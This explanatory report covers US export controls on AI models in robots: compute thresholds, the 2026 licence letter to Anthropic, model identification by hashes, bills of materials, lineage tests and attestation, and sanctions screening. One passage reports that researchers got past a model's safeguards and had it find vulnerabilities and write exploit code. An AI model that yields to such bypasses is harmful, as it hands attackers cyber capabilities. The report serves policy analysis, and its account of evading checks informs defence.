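The gap is roughly a factor of 1,000, and 4E091 would have excluded both models anyway because their weights are open. Newer robot models are probably larger, but a model small enough to run onboard would still need an enormous amount of training data to reach the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters, for example, would need 2,400 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times what Meta used for Llama 2.

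Only large general-purpose models come near 10²⁶, and a robot would normally call those over a network. So the entry would have applied mainly to weights that stay on the developer's servers.

Training compute is also a poor guide to what a small model can do. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a large model and trains a smaller one on the answers, so the small model can acquire some of the large one's skills with fairly little training compute. A drone's target-recognition model may also need far less training than OpenVLA, which has to understand instructions and control an arm. A threshold low enough to include the drone's model would also include a vast number of harmless image-recognition models.

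### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of two named models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

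Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

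The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says weaker models on the market could do the same. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as enabling a cyber weapon. Anthropic and Sacks both had a stake in the dispute, and the legal questions don't depend on which of them was right.

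Commerce cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against exports to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It did not rely on entry 4E091, though that entry was still formally in the regulations. Mayer Brown considers it new for the department to treat an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In the letter, Commerce also treated remote use of a model as a "release" of that technology. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were all still on its website in June.

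A Fable user sees the answer to a prompt but not the model's weights, architecture or source code. The government could reply that a determined user can extract much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it. At least under existing law, the objections to the letter look stronger than the case for it.

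Commerce dropped the licence requirement before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reported a suit by an American customer with developers in Canada. On 26 June, three days after the customer sued, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June the department dropped the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The court may therefore never have to decide the question.

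Commerce learned of the problem from a report by another company's researchers, and no export filing would have revealed it. Government specialists then tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, which would not include a navigation model for warehouse robots.

### The law in December 2026

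Even with 4E091 gone, an unpublished model can need a licence if it is software or technology for a listed machine, or because of its destination, recipient or use. Commerce can also send an order by letter to a model's developer. These letters are confidential, and the public could read Anthropic's only because Bloomberg published it four days later, so outsiders can't be sure whether any other model is under a similar order.

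BIS could replace these letters with a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use the 0Y521 series, a holding category on the control list, once it has worked out which technical features of a model concern it. Robot makers would then at least know what to look for.

### Four ways to supply a robot with a model

Suppose first that the Ohio company trains its own navigation model, keeps the weights secret and installs them before the robots leave for Singapore, so that it exports software as well as machines. Neither is on the control list, so the company needs no licence to send the model to an ordinary buyer. If the robot were a listed item, US rules would still offer an exception for the minimum object-code software needed to operate equipment that the exporter may lawfully ship. In practice, the same export terms usually apply to the model and the machine. If the buyer were on the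 Entity List, the company would usually need a licence for both.

If the robots instead send camera images to a server in Ohio and receive driving commands, the weights never leave the United States. Under the older BIS opinions, this remote use is not an export of the model. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that a model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. Driving commands are plainly not in that class. Under the reading in the June letter, though, a foreign customer's robot might need a licence just to use the model. Tech Policy Press observes that export controls assume separate transfers of an identifiable item between two parties, so they fit poorly with a service that anyone can call at any time. A fleet of robots in constant contact with a server is an extreme case of such a service.

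Sanctions can cover such a service even where export controls do not. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain cloud-based services. Although a networked model is harder to bring under export law than a stored one, a government can stop it much faster. Anthropic disabled its models worldwide within hours of the letter, whereas a company that has shipped weights inside ten robots may have no way to get them back.

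The military case is harder. Suppose a company downloads an open model, trains it further on images of armoured vehicles and sells the result to a drone maker. The original weights are exempt, but the new ones are not, because the company has not published them. The new weights would still have fallen outside 4E091, whose compute test required at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of further training, about a thousand times as many as OpenVLA's robot training took.

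The older tests of design and purpose work better here. SIPRI notes that developers select and label training data for a purpose, so the data can indicate whether they "specially designed" the model for a listed item. Thousands of labelled pictures of tanks, for example, would be fairly good evidence that they did. Arms producers often prepare or commission their own data, which makes the link easier to show. If a company made the model for a weapon, the State Department's rules would probably apply instead of BIS's. But the evidence is in the company's training records, and an official who had only the weights would need technical means to work out what the model was for.

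The drone maker could also use an open model without modifying it for military use, since many published models already recognise trucks and people. The model would then remain outside the export regulations, although the drone might need a licence because of its buyer or use. Separate US rules restrict the help that Americans may give to certain foreign military and intelligence users. If a foreign army downloads and fine-tunes an open model itself, there may be no American exporter.

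Finally, the company can ship the robots without a model and let the distributor download it in Singapore. The download is then a separate export of software, and any licence requirement for the model still applies. Because the download happens later, the distributor may already have sold the robots on, so the company has to check who is downloading the file and where. If the company keeps the file on a server in Ireland, the transfer to Singapore is a re-export, which US law may also cover. The same issues arise with later updates.

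Open models make a robot sold without an AI model even harder to control, because the new owner can download the weights from a public website and the manufacturer may never learn which model the robot runs. If the manufacturer knows at the time of sale that a military buyer will install a targeting model, that knowledge bears on whether the robot itself needs a licence. Otherwise, an agency may learn almost nothing from a truthful classification of the robot about what it will do.

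### Rules outside the United States

Many countries base their export-control lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees on common controls for arms and dual-use goods. Its munitions list has separate entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22), and its dual-use list ties both to particular items. National authorities disagree about how strictly to read "specially designed", so a company could need a licence for a model in one member country but not in another.

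The common standard for unlisted items, as SIPRI describes it, covers uses in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery systems, and military uses in places under a United Nations arms embargo. Russia is under no such embargo, so the standard would not stop an unlisted model from going into a Russian attack drone. The United States and the EU rely on their own measures against Russia to prevent that.

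SIPRI proposes that governments specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on the "required" and "specially designed" tests. Governments could also list specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, or extend military end-use controls to more destinations and users. For machines, this approach seems more promising than a compute threshold, because a targeting model is dangerous because of what it does, even if it is small. It would not solve the problem of general models, since SIPRI accepts that controls cannot cover every widely useful model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. New Wassenaar entries also need the agreement of all members, including Russia.

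China's export rules could cover model weights. Its Export Control Law of 2020 includes technical data related to controlled items. In August of that year, the commerce and science ministries added personalised recommendation technology and AI interactive interfaces to the catalogue of technologies that need a licence to leave the country. The change gave the Chinese government a say over TikTok's algorithm while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell the app's American business. The additions describe technologies by function and do not mention model weights or training compute, so it is uncertain how they would apply to a closed robot-control model.

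Meanwhile, Chinese developers have been giving model weights away. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) names Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies that now lead open-weight releases. Moonshot scheduled the full release of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for late July 2026. The model is far too large for a robot's own processor, but a robot maker could run it on a server or use it to train a smaller model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that access to open models is more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. Beijing could restrict new releases, but it could not recall copies robot makers abroad have already downloaded.

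## How a model can be identified

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic identified two AI models by their product names. That was enough because one company held the weights and knew which servers ran them. A name is much less useful for a robot, whose owner can rename a file of weights in seconds. Even the names in the letter were imprecise, since Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one underlying model. An agency has to decide what counts as the same model before it can check a robot's model against a list.

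### Four meanings of "the same model"

Suppose the Ohio company releases version 2.1 of its navigation model and puts an exact copy in each of its ten robots. For a cheaper robot with less memory, it compresses the model through quantization, storing each weight with fewer bits. The distributor in Singapore fine-tunes its copy by training it a little further on images from its own warehouses. A competitor records how the robots drive and trains a new network from scratch to imitate them, which is a form of distillation.

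| Compared with the original | Identical file | Same version | Shared lineage | Similar behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in another robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compressed copy | No | Yes, if the company keeps the label | Yes | Nearly the same |
| Distributor's fine-tuned model | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Competitor's imitation | No | No | No | Yes, if the imitation is good |

Two models share a lineage if one inherited its weights from the other, or if both inherited them from a common ancestor. An agency that wants to stop the spread of one company's weights needs to establish lineage. An agency concerned with what a drone can do needs to know how its model behaves, because an imitation may be just as capable as the original.

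Under the withdrawn control-list entry 4E091, the test for closed models built on open ones depended on both lineage and computing power. An official could not have applied that test from the model file alone, because weights do not record how much computing was used to train them.

### What a hash can prove

A cryptographic hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody has published a way to make two different files that produce the same SHA-256 string.

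Imagine a model with a single weight, 11, saved as a text file that contains only those two digits.

| What happens to the model | Weight | SHA-256 string begins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 11 | 4fc82b26 |
| Someone copies it | 11 | 4fc82b26 |
| Fine-tuning shifts the weight slightly | 12 | 6b51d431 |
| A developer merges it with a model whose weight is 15, by averaging | 13 | 3fdba35f |
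| Compression rounds the weight to the nearest ten | 10 | 4a44dc15 |

The hash strings for 11 and 12 are as different as those of two unrelated files. A real model has millions or billions of weights, and changing any one of them changes the hash just as completely. Even saving the same weights in another file format produces a new hash.

If the hash of a robot's model matches one on a list, the robot almost certainly holds the listed file. If it does not match, the official has learned very little, because altering a file changes its hash. Hashes therefore suit a list of permitted models better than a list of forbidden ones, since a forbidden model could pass the check once its file was altered. A list of permitted models does require paperwork. A company that updates one model every month for three types of processor module would have to register 36 hashes a year.

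A company reveals little by disclosing a hash of a model's weights, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. For the same reason, an official cannot work out from the hash what the model does.

### Bills of materials for AI

An official needs more than a hash to look up a model, and companies already have formats for recording the other information. The most detailed government guidance is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), which covers software bills of materials for AI systems. It has thirteen fields for each model, including name, unique identifier, version, date of the last update, producer and licence. Another field holds a hash of the weights or the model file. The description should include the model's lineage, such as which earlier model the developer fine-tuned or distilled. A separate field links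 to a list of the hardware, so a company could connect a model to the processor in the same robot.

The guidance is voluntary and intended for cybersecurity. It has no field for training compute. The working group considered a field for how autonomously a system makes decisions but left it out, noting that countries may handle this differently, including through safety rules. An official judging whether a drone can choose its own targets would probably have wanted that field.

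The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the general rules for software lists in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds a hash for each component but no fields specific to AI. It defines the hash as that of an executable file and lets authors leave out files that are not code. Weights are data, so a company could plausibly list the program that runs its model and omit the model. Authors should now also state whether missing information is unknown to them or being withheld, so if a supplier withholds the name of a parent model, an official would at least know to ask about it.

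Most companies write these lists in one of two machine-readable formats. In one of them, CycloneDX, a model's entry can name its "ancestors" and describe its architecture, training data and intended uses. The worked example in CycloneDX's *ai models and model cards* is a text-to-speech model, version 2.0, whose ancestor is version 0.9.0 of a model that predicts speech sounds. The example has no hash for either model, so a reader with a model file could not confirm that it was the one described.

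The other format, SPDX, has an AI profile with optional fields for the type of model, its training and its degree of autonomy. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require only that each model have one declared licence and one that the record's author has concluded applies. They do not require a hash or the name of a parent model.

| Field | Use to an export-control officer | What the officer can rely on |
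|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Recognising an exact copy | The officer's own calculation, with access to the file |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Checking that the description roughly fits | The file itself |
| Parent model | Finding out whether the model derives from a listed or a published one | The supplier's word, unless a lineage test is possible |
| Name, version and identifier | Finding earlier rulings on the model | The supplier's word |
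| Producer | Checking the developer against lists of restricted parties | The supplier's word |
| Training data and intended use | Judging whether the developer "specially designed" the model for a listed item | The supplier's word, or its records in an audit |
| Link to the hardware list | Connecting the model to a chip | The supplier's word, until someone opens the machine |

Neither format ensures that entries are true. Ecma's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) leaves the checking of accuracy and completeness to others, and CISA also treats it as out of scope. A digital signature on the list shows only who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

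In a Paperwork Reduction Act notice for its connected-car rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that car makers upload a software list with the hash, version, supplier and unique identifier of each component. The proposal covered cars sold in the United States, not exports.

### Tracing lineage from the weights

The parent-model field is empty for more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models, according to a count cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Researchers have therefore looked for ways to establish a model's parentage from its weights.

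Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a test for networks made of residual blocks, a design that most current language models use. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its input. The test multiplies the weight matrices in a block to get one square matrix, M, and splits it into two parts:

M = (tr(M) ÷ d) × I + E

Here I is the identity matrix, d is the number of rows in M, and tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal. Independently trained networks resemble each other in the first part, so similarity there is not evidence of common ancestry. The remainder, E, is specific to a model and its descendants. The lineage score is calculated by comparing the two models' remainders in each block and averaging the similarities. It is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

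Thakur and Khoury trained their own small models so that they would know for certain which were related. They compared 52 pairs of simple networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters each. Some descendants had been fine-tuned or compressed, and others had lost up to 70 percent of their weights. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Rearranging a model's weights without changing its behaviour did not affect the score, though it weakened or defeated simpler comparisons.

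The test then correctly sorted ten public models into three descendants of Llama 2 and seven unrelated models with the same architecture. This is encouraging for identifying models inside robots, because OpenVLA, the robot-arm model discussed earlier, also descends from Llama 2.

The guarantee against false alarms is much weaker than these results suggest. The test classifies two models as related if their score is higher than every score between the reference model and *n* independently trained ones. This limits the false-alarm rate to at most 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). With seven independent models, the limit is 12.5 percent, and an agency would need 99 to guarantee 1 percent. The real rate may be far lower, but few model designs have close to 99 independently trained examples to prove it.

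Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that needs less data. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a roughly 15-gigabyte model, always at the same positions, and compares the sample with samples from 37 well-known base models. In one trial, a compressed copy of the language model Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Compression changes the hash completely but hardly affects this comparison, which matters because robots often run compressed models.

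The researchers tested the tool on 15 public models whose developers had documented their parentage. They compared each model with eight possible parents, which gave 13 pairs that were true matches and 107 that were not. The tool identified all 13 matches and raised no false alarms. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 percent, even if the comparisons were independent. Hugging Face holds about 2.9 million models, so if an agency compared all of them with one controlled model, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 2,900 wrong matches.

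The tool can also estimate each parent model's share of a merged model. In the example with one weight, 13 is half of 11 plus half of 15, but many other mixtures would give 13 too. With about half a million sampled weights, only one mixture fits well. For one published merge, the tool recovered the shares to within 0.011.

All these comparisons need the weights of both models. An agency could download an open model, but it would have to get a closed one from the developer, and a robot maker may have encrypted the copy inside the machine. Thakur and Khoury's test also needs two models with the same number of layers and the same width, so it could not link a small model in a drone to a much larger one.

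Distillation is a more serious gap. A distilled model starts from fresh weights, so it has no inherited pattern to find, and both research teams treat distillation as outside the scope of their methods. A lineage test could therefore find no relation between a drone's model and the controlled model whose outputs it was trained on.

Most scores also stay the same when the two models are swapped, so they can't show which model descends from the other. If an American and a Chinese model turn out to be related, either may descend from the other, or both from a third. *Witness Overlap* (2026) proposes using another model from the same family to work out which descends from which. From a fine-tuned model, its parent and its sibling lie in roughly the same direction, because both differ from it by the changes made in its own fine-tuning. An agency would need a suitable third model to make this comparison.

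### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir report that the group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer of the two models and compared the resulting curves. The correlation was 0.927, versus roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it.

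The figure is suggestive but far from proof. A curve with one value per layer summarises billions of weights very coarsely, and the range for unrelated models came from the same anonymous group. An official who saw only the 0.927 would not have known whether it was high. Bin Adil and Aamir conclude that a tool should show the scores of unrelated models next to every result and give no verdict in doubtful cases. They describe a positive result only as "statistically consistent with derivation", because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. An export-control agency might weigh those errors differently when choosing which shipments to inspect, but it would need stronger evidence to penalise a company.

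### Tests that need only the outputs

If an agency cannot get the weights, it can still query a model and study its outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprinting method that runs each model 250 times and measures how similar their outputs are. It also works on models that share no weights, so it might detect a distilled model that a weight comparison would miss. But two models can behave alike because their developers used similar data. The method is meant to suggest relationships for closer investigation.

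*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that offers more specific evidence. Language models tend to memorise training examples, and later examples leave stronger traces. If a developer shuffled the examples at random, an independent model's behaviour should not correlate with their order, so a correlation in a suspect model points to a connection. The test can even work on text the suspect model has produced, but it requires the original training order. For a closed model, an agency would have to ask the developer for that order.

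Tests that use only a model's outputs generally reveal less about its ancestry than tests that use its weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that two existing output-based methods can link or group models but cannot show which came first. An earlier method can show the order, but it needs the weights.

All these output tests are for language models. A navigation model produces steering commands, so an agency would have to develop a new test and feed the robot suitable camera images. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also alter it further. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had thought robust, and they do not claim that their own tool would catch a determined opponent. Watermarks, which a developer builds into a model before release, are not a safe alternative. A 2022 survey that Thakur and Khoury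 cite found none that reliably survived both fine-tuning and the removal of weights.

### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, a robot could report over a network which software it had started with, and an official would not need to handle the machine. At power-on, the processor first runs a small program that the chip maker has fixed permanently in the hardware. This program computes the hash of the next piece of software before starting it. That software does the same for the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. If the robot maker has set it up this way, the chain also includes the file of weights. A protected part of the chip combines the hashes into a running record:

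new record = hash(old record, hash of the next component)

Until the next restart, software can add to the record but cannot rewrite it, so a change to any component changes the final value. To check the robot, an agency's server sends it a random number. The protected part of the chip signs this number and the record with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The server verifies the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the record with the expected value. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old answer.

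The robot therefore needs a processor with a protected key and a first program that cannot be changed. A humanoid with several computers needs such a processor in each computer that can run a model. The chip maker has to vouch for the keys, and the robot maker has to tell the agency which values to expect. Hashing speed is a smaller problem, since a chip that hashes one gigabyte a second would need about four seconds for the 4.4-gigabyte compressed Mistral model.

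Part of the hardware needed to identify a model already exists. Many processors, including Nvidia's Jetson modules, support secure boot, which stops a device from starting software that lacks an approved signature. But secure boot by itself doesn't send reports to anyone, and the robot maker has to switch it on.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine similar security features for chips in data centres. They conclude that these features could eventually reveal a great deal about how chips are used, but still have unsolved technical problems and severe security risks, such as suppliers that one side does not trust. One unsolved problem is how to verify which code a chip runs and where the model is stored in memory when the operator is trying to hide both.

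The study concerns thousands of chips working for months, so it does not establish how well attestation would work in robots. Attestation should be easier in a warehouse robot, which normally runs a few known programs, than in a data centre, which may run whatever its customers send. But physical security is worse, because a robot's owner can take it to a workshop, open it and work on the chip for weeks.

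A genuine report covers the software at start-up, so a model that the robot loads an hour later may not appear in it. It also does not cover a model on a remote server or a second computer that the owner has added. Attestation also has the same weakness as hashes. If the distributor in Singapore fine-tunes the navigation model, the agency receives an unfamiliar value and cannot tell from it whether the robot has learned the layout of a new warehouse or how to recognise tanks. If the owner disconnects the robot, the agency receives no report and cannot tell from its absence whether the robot was disconnected or had a flat battery.

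## What screening matches: names, owners and origins

Screening software checks the names and addresses of the people and companies in a transaction against government lists. It doesn't check the product, so an exporter can screen a sale without knowing which chip or AI model a robot contains.

In the United States, the two most important lists are the Entity List and the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, whose property Americans must freeze. BIS has further lists of military end users, of parties that have lost their export privileges and of parties whose use of American goods it could not verify. The International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, merges these and other lists into one searchable file, which it updates every morning with whatever the responsible agencies have supplied. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists, counts 20,788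 searchable entries in the file: 12,208 organisations and other legal entities, 7,251 people, 955 ships and 374 aircraft.

BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) identifies the parties to check as the purchaser, any intermediary such as a forwarding agent, the ultimate consignee and the end user. These parties do not include the maker of the robot's processor, so exporters don't search for its name unless it also buys or handles the goods. BIS only recommends screening, but an exporter that ships to a listed party without the required licence breaks the law whether or not it checked.

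### How a name match works

A company whose name is in Chinese, Russian or Arabic can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so the government's search tool also looks for near matches. It counts how many small changes turn one name into another. In the International Trade Administration's example, "star" is one change away from "stir", "stars" and "tar". According to the Department of Commerce, the measure is the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which also counts swapping two neighbouring letters as one change.

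A simple way to turn the distance into a percentage is:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name)

Commercial products use more complex scores, but this one is enough to show the problem. Suppose BIS lists a fictional Chinese company called Xinghe Robotics.

| Name in the sale | Who it really is | Changes | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing He Robotics | The listed company | 1 | 94% |
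| Xinhe Robotics | An unrelated company | 1 | 93% |
| Hsing-ho Robotics | The listed company, in an older transliteration | 4 | 76% |
| Galaxy Robotics | The listed company, with its name translated | 6 | 60% |
| Bright Path Trading | A new shell company that buys for the listed company | At least 13 | At most 32% |

Most customers of one commercial product set the alert threshold at 80 percent, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*. With the formula above, that threshold would flag the innocent Xinhe and miss the listed company under two of its names. Lowering it to 60 percent would catch the translated name, but would also flag any company with a six-letter name followed by "Robotics".

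The Treasury's search tool also compares names by sound, so it might match "Hsing-ho" to "Xinghe". OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains that only the name field allows for such spelling differences. The other fields compare characters.

False matches add up quickly because the software compares every customer with every entry. If an innocent customer's name had a one-in-a-million chance of resembling any given entry closely enough to trigger an alert, a company with 5,000 customers would still get about 100 false alerts from a list of this size. Someone has to check each alert by comparing addresses, company officers, lines of business and contact details, as BIS recommends for near matches.

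BIS tells exporters to ignore small differences between addresses. "Queens Road East" and "Queens Street East" count as the same place if the building and number agree, and a missing building name doesn't matter if the rest is specific enough. An unlisted company that shares an address with a listed one is a red flag, the bureau's term for a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before shipping. BIS can also list an address as a high diversion risk. Certain exports to any company there then need a licence, so a company can't avoid the requirement by changing its name.

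Adjusting the threshold would not find the shell company in the last row. If it buys robots for Xinghe to get round the listing, the transaction is probably illegal, but the exporter could not tell that from the company's name. BIS can add the company to the list after learning of it, but this requires a majority vote of a committee from several departments and a published rule. By then, the owners may have registered another company.

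### Who owns the buyer

Under the Treasury's 50 percent rule, a company is generally blocked if one or more blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed. For example, a robot maker would be blocked if two blocked investors owned 30 and 20 percent of it.

The US test also covers indirect ownership. If a blocked person owns 50 percent of a holding company, and the holding company owns 50 percent of a robot maker, the robot maker is blocked too. The holding company itself counts as blocked, so its whole stake counts, even though the blocked person's indirect share of the robot maker is only 25 percent. If the blocked person had owned 49 percent of the holding company, neither company would be blocked on this ground. Kharon, a company that sells ownership research, points out that the US test counts ownership, not control.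 The test applies to a blocked company's subsidiaries but not to its parents. EU sanctions can also reach a company that a listed person controls without owning half of it.

The Entity List traditionally had no such rule, so BIS applied the list's restrictions to a listed company but not to a "legally distinct" subsidiary, unless it listed the subsidiary too. In September 2025 the bureau adopted the Treasury's test in its affiliates rule. Any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties automatically became subject to Entity List restrictions, and the same applied to subsidiaries of listed military end users and of certain sanctioned parties. BIS argued that listed firms could otherwise keep creating new companies, and that adding them one by one was taking a great deal of effort.

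Under the affiliates rule, a clean search result was also no longer enough, because the government's combined list would not contain every company under Entity List restrictions. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but could not establish the size of the owner's stake had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception. A significant minority stake or a shared board member was a red flag. BIS admitted that checking ownership would take longer than checking names, especially where records are poor, but expected companies to manage because they already did similar work for the Treasury.

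The rule was in force for only six weeks. The US government agreed to suspend it in a trade deal with China, which it announced on 1 November 2025 (International Trade Insights, 2025). BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of measures against 11 American companies by two months (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*, 2026).

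In December 2026 the affiliates rule is still suspended, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. It may also change, because BIS has yet to consider the public comments on it and asked in 2025 whether the ownership threshold should be lower than 50 percent.

For now, an exporter may sell to a listed company's separate subsidiary without an Entity List licence, provided the goods are not really for the parent. BIS encourages extra checks but requires no particular ownership search. The rule for foreign branches is less clear. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* quoted the bureau's example of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, an office the Entity List had generally not covered before September 2025. But the bureau's current answers treat a listed company's branches as part of the company, without limiting this to branches in the same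 country. An exporter selling robots through such an office would be unwise to rely on the older reading.

The headquarters rule for advanced computing items has stayed in force since November 2023. It makes the need for a licence depend on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based, even if neither company is on a list.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement to another section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, some companies were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. By then Chinese companies had reportedly bought large numbers of chips through foreign subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware repeated an estimate in the hundreds of thousands, but it came from a single source quoted by the South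 China Morning Post.

| Rule | Which companies it covers | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury 50 percent rule | Those at least half owned by blocked persons | Nearly all dealings by Americans | In force |
| Entity List | The listed company itself | Exports named in its entry, often everything under US export law | In force |
| Affiliates rule | Those at least half owned by listed companies | Generally the same exports as for the owner | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
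| Headquarters rule | Those based in, or with an ultimate parent in, an arms-embargoed country or Macau | Advanced computing items | In force |

Suppose Xinghe, whose entry covers everything under US export law, owns a separate company in Hungary that builds delivery robots for civilian customers. An American supplier can sell that company Jetson Thor modules without a licence today, because the subsidiary is unlisted and Thor is below the performance threshold. If the affiliates rule returns in January, the same sale will need a licence. A chip above the threshold needs one with or without that rule, because the parent company is Chinese.

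A search for the Hungarian company's name and address would produce no alert in any of these cases. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) advises exporters to research the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users. Crowell & Moring recommend tracing the ultimate beneficial owners. The May guidance does not specify what percentage of ownership makes one company another's "ultimate parent", so the exporter may need a legal judgement as well as a company register.

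### When the maker of a part matters

The Entity List restricts what can be sent to a listed company, but BIS says it does not prohibit buying from one. Separate import rules, such as the one for connected cars, can still ban a part because of its maker's nationality. BIS does consider a purchase from a listed company a red flag if the goods are American or otherwise subject to US export law, because they may have reached the company illegally.

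A part's history can still make it unlawful to handle. General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations forbids anyone to sell, buy, use, transport or service an item subject to US export law if they know that someone has broken that law in connection with it. "Knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable.

BIS used this prohibition on 13 May 2025 to warn companies against using Chinese AI chips. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three Huawei processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It covers all chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds and come from a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law is likely to apply to such chips even if a Chinese factory made them. The designer probably needed a licence to send its design to the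 factory, and the factory needed another to deliver the finished chips. Unless BIS granted those licences, anyone who uses the chips may be breaking the law.

In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Lichtenbaum (2025) compares the Ascend warning with a list of aircraft that BIS published after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The list named planes that had apparently flown to Russia in violation of US rules, so maintenance companies could hardly claim afterwards that they didn't know. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, thinks the Ascend warning has the same effect on the whole industry. But a plane is much easier to identify than a chip, because its registration is painted on the outside.

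Robots and cars usually contain smaller chips from the same families. Huawei's Ascend 310, designed for cameras and other devices, performs 16 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 128. Huawei has advertised its MDC 810 car computer at more than 400 trillion operations per second. If those are eight-bit operations, the whole computer has a TPP of roughly 3,200, still well below the threshold of 4,800 for chips outside data centres. The presumption in the warning therefore does not seem to cover either product, even though the maker and brand are the same.

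The prohibition also applies to weaker chips, boards and assemblies if the company handling them knows of a violation. A special version of the foreign direct product rule applies to Huawei and has no minimum performance threshold, so a factory could have needed a licence to make even a modest chip for Huawei. For these weaker items, however, BIS has not told the public to presume a violation, so the government would have to show what the robot maker or its customer knew.

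If a machine did contain one of the named chips, the guidance would probably apply to it. In *Rescind and Replace* (2025), Arnold & Porter interprets the guidance as covering products that incorporate such chips. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have gone further in meetings with industry, saying that a company could violate the prohibition by supplying a part that someone else will install in a server with a covered chip, or by updating software that supports the chip. By the same logic, an American firm could violate it by supplying a camera or a navigation update for a robot with such a chip.

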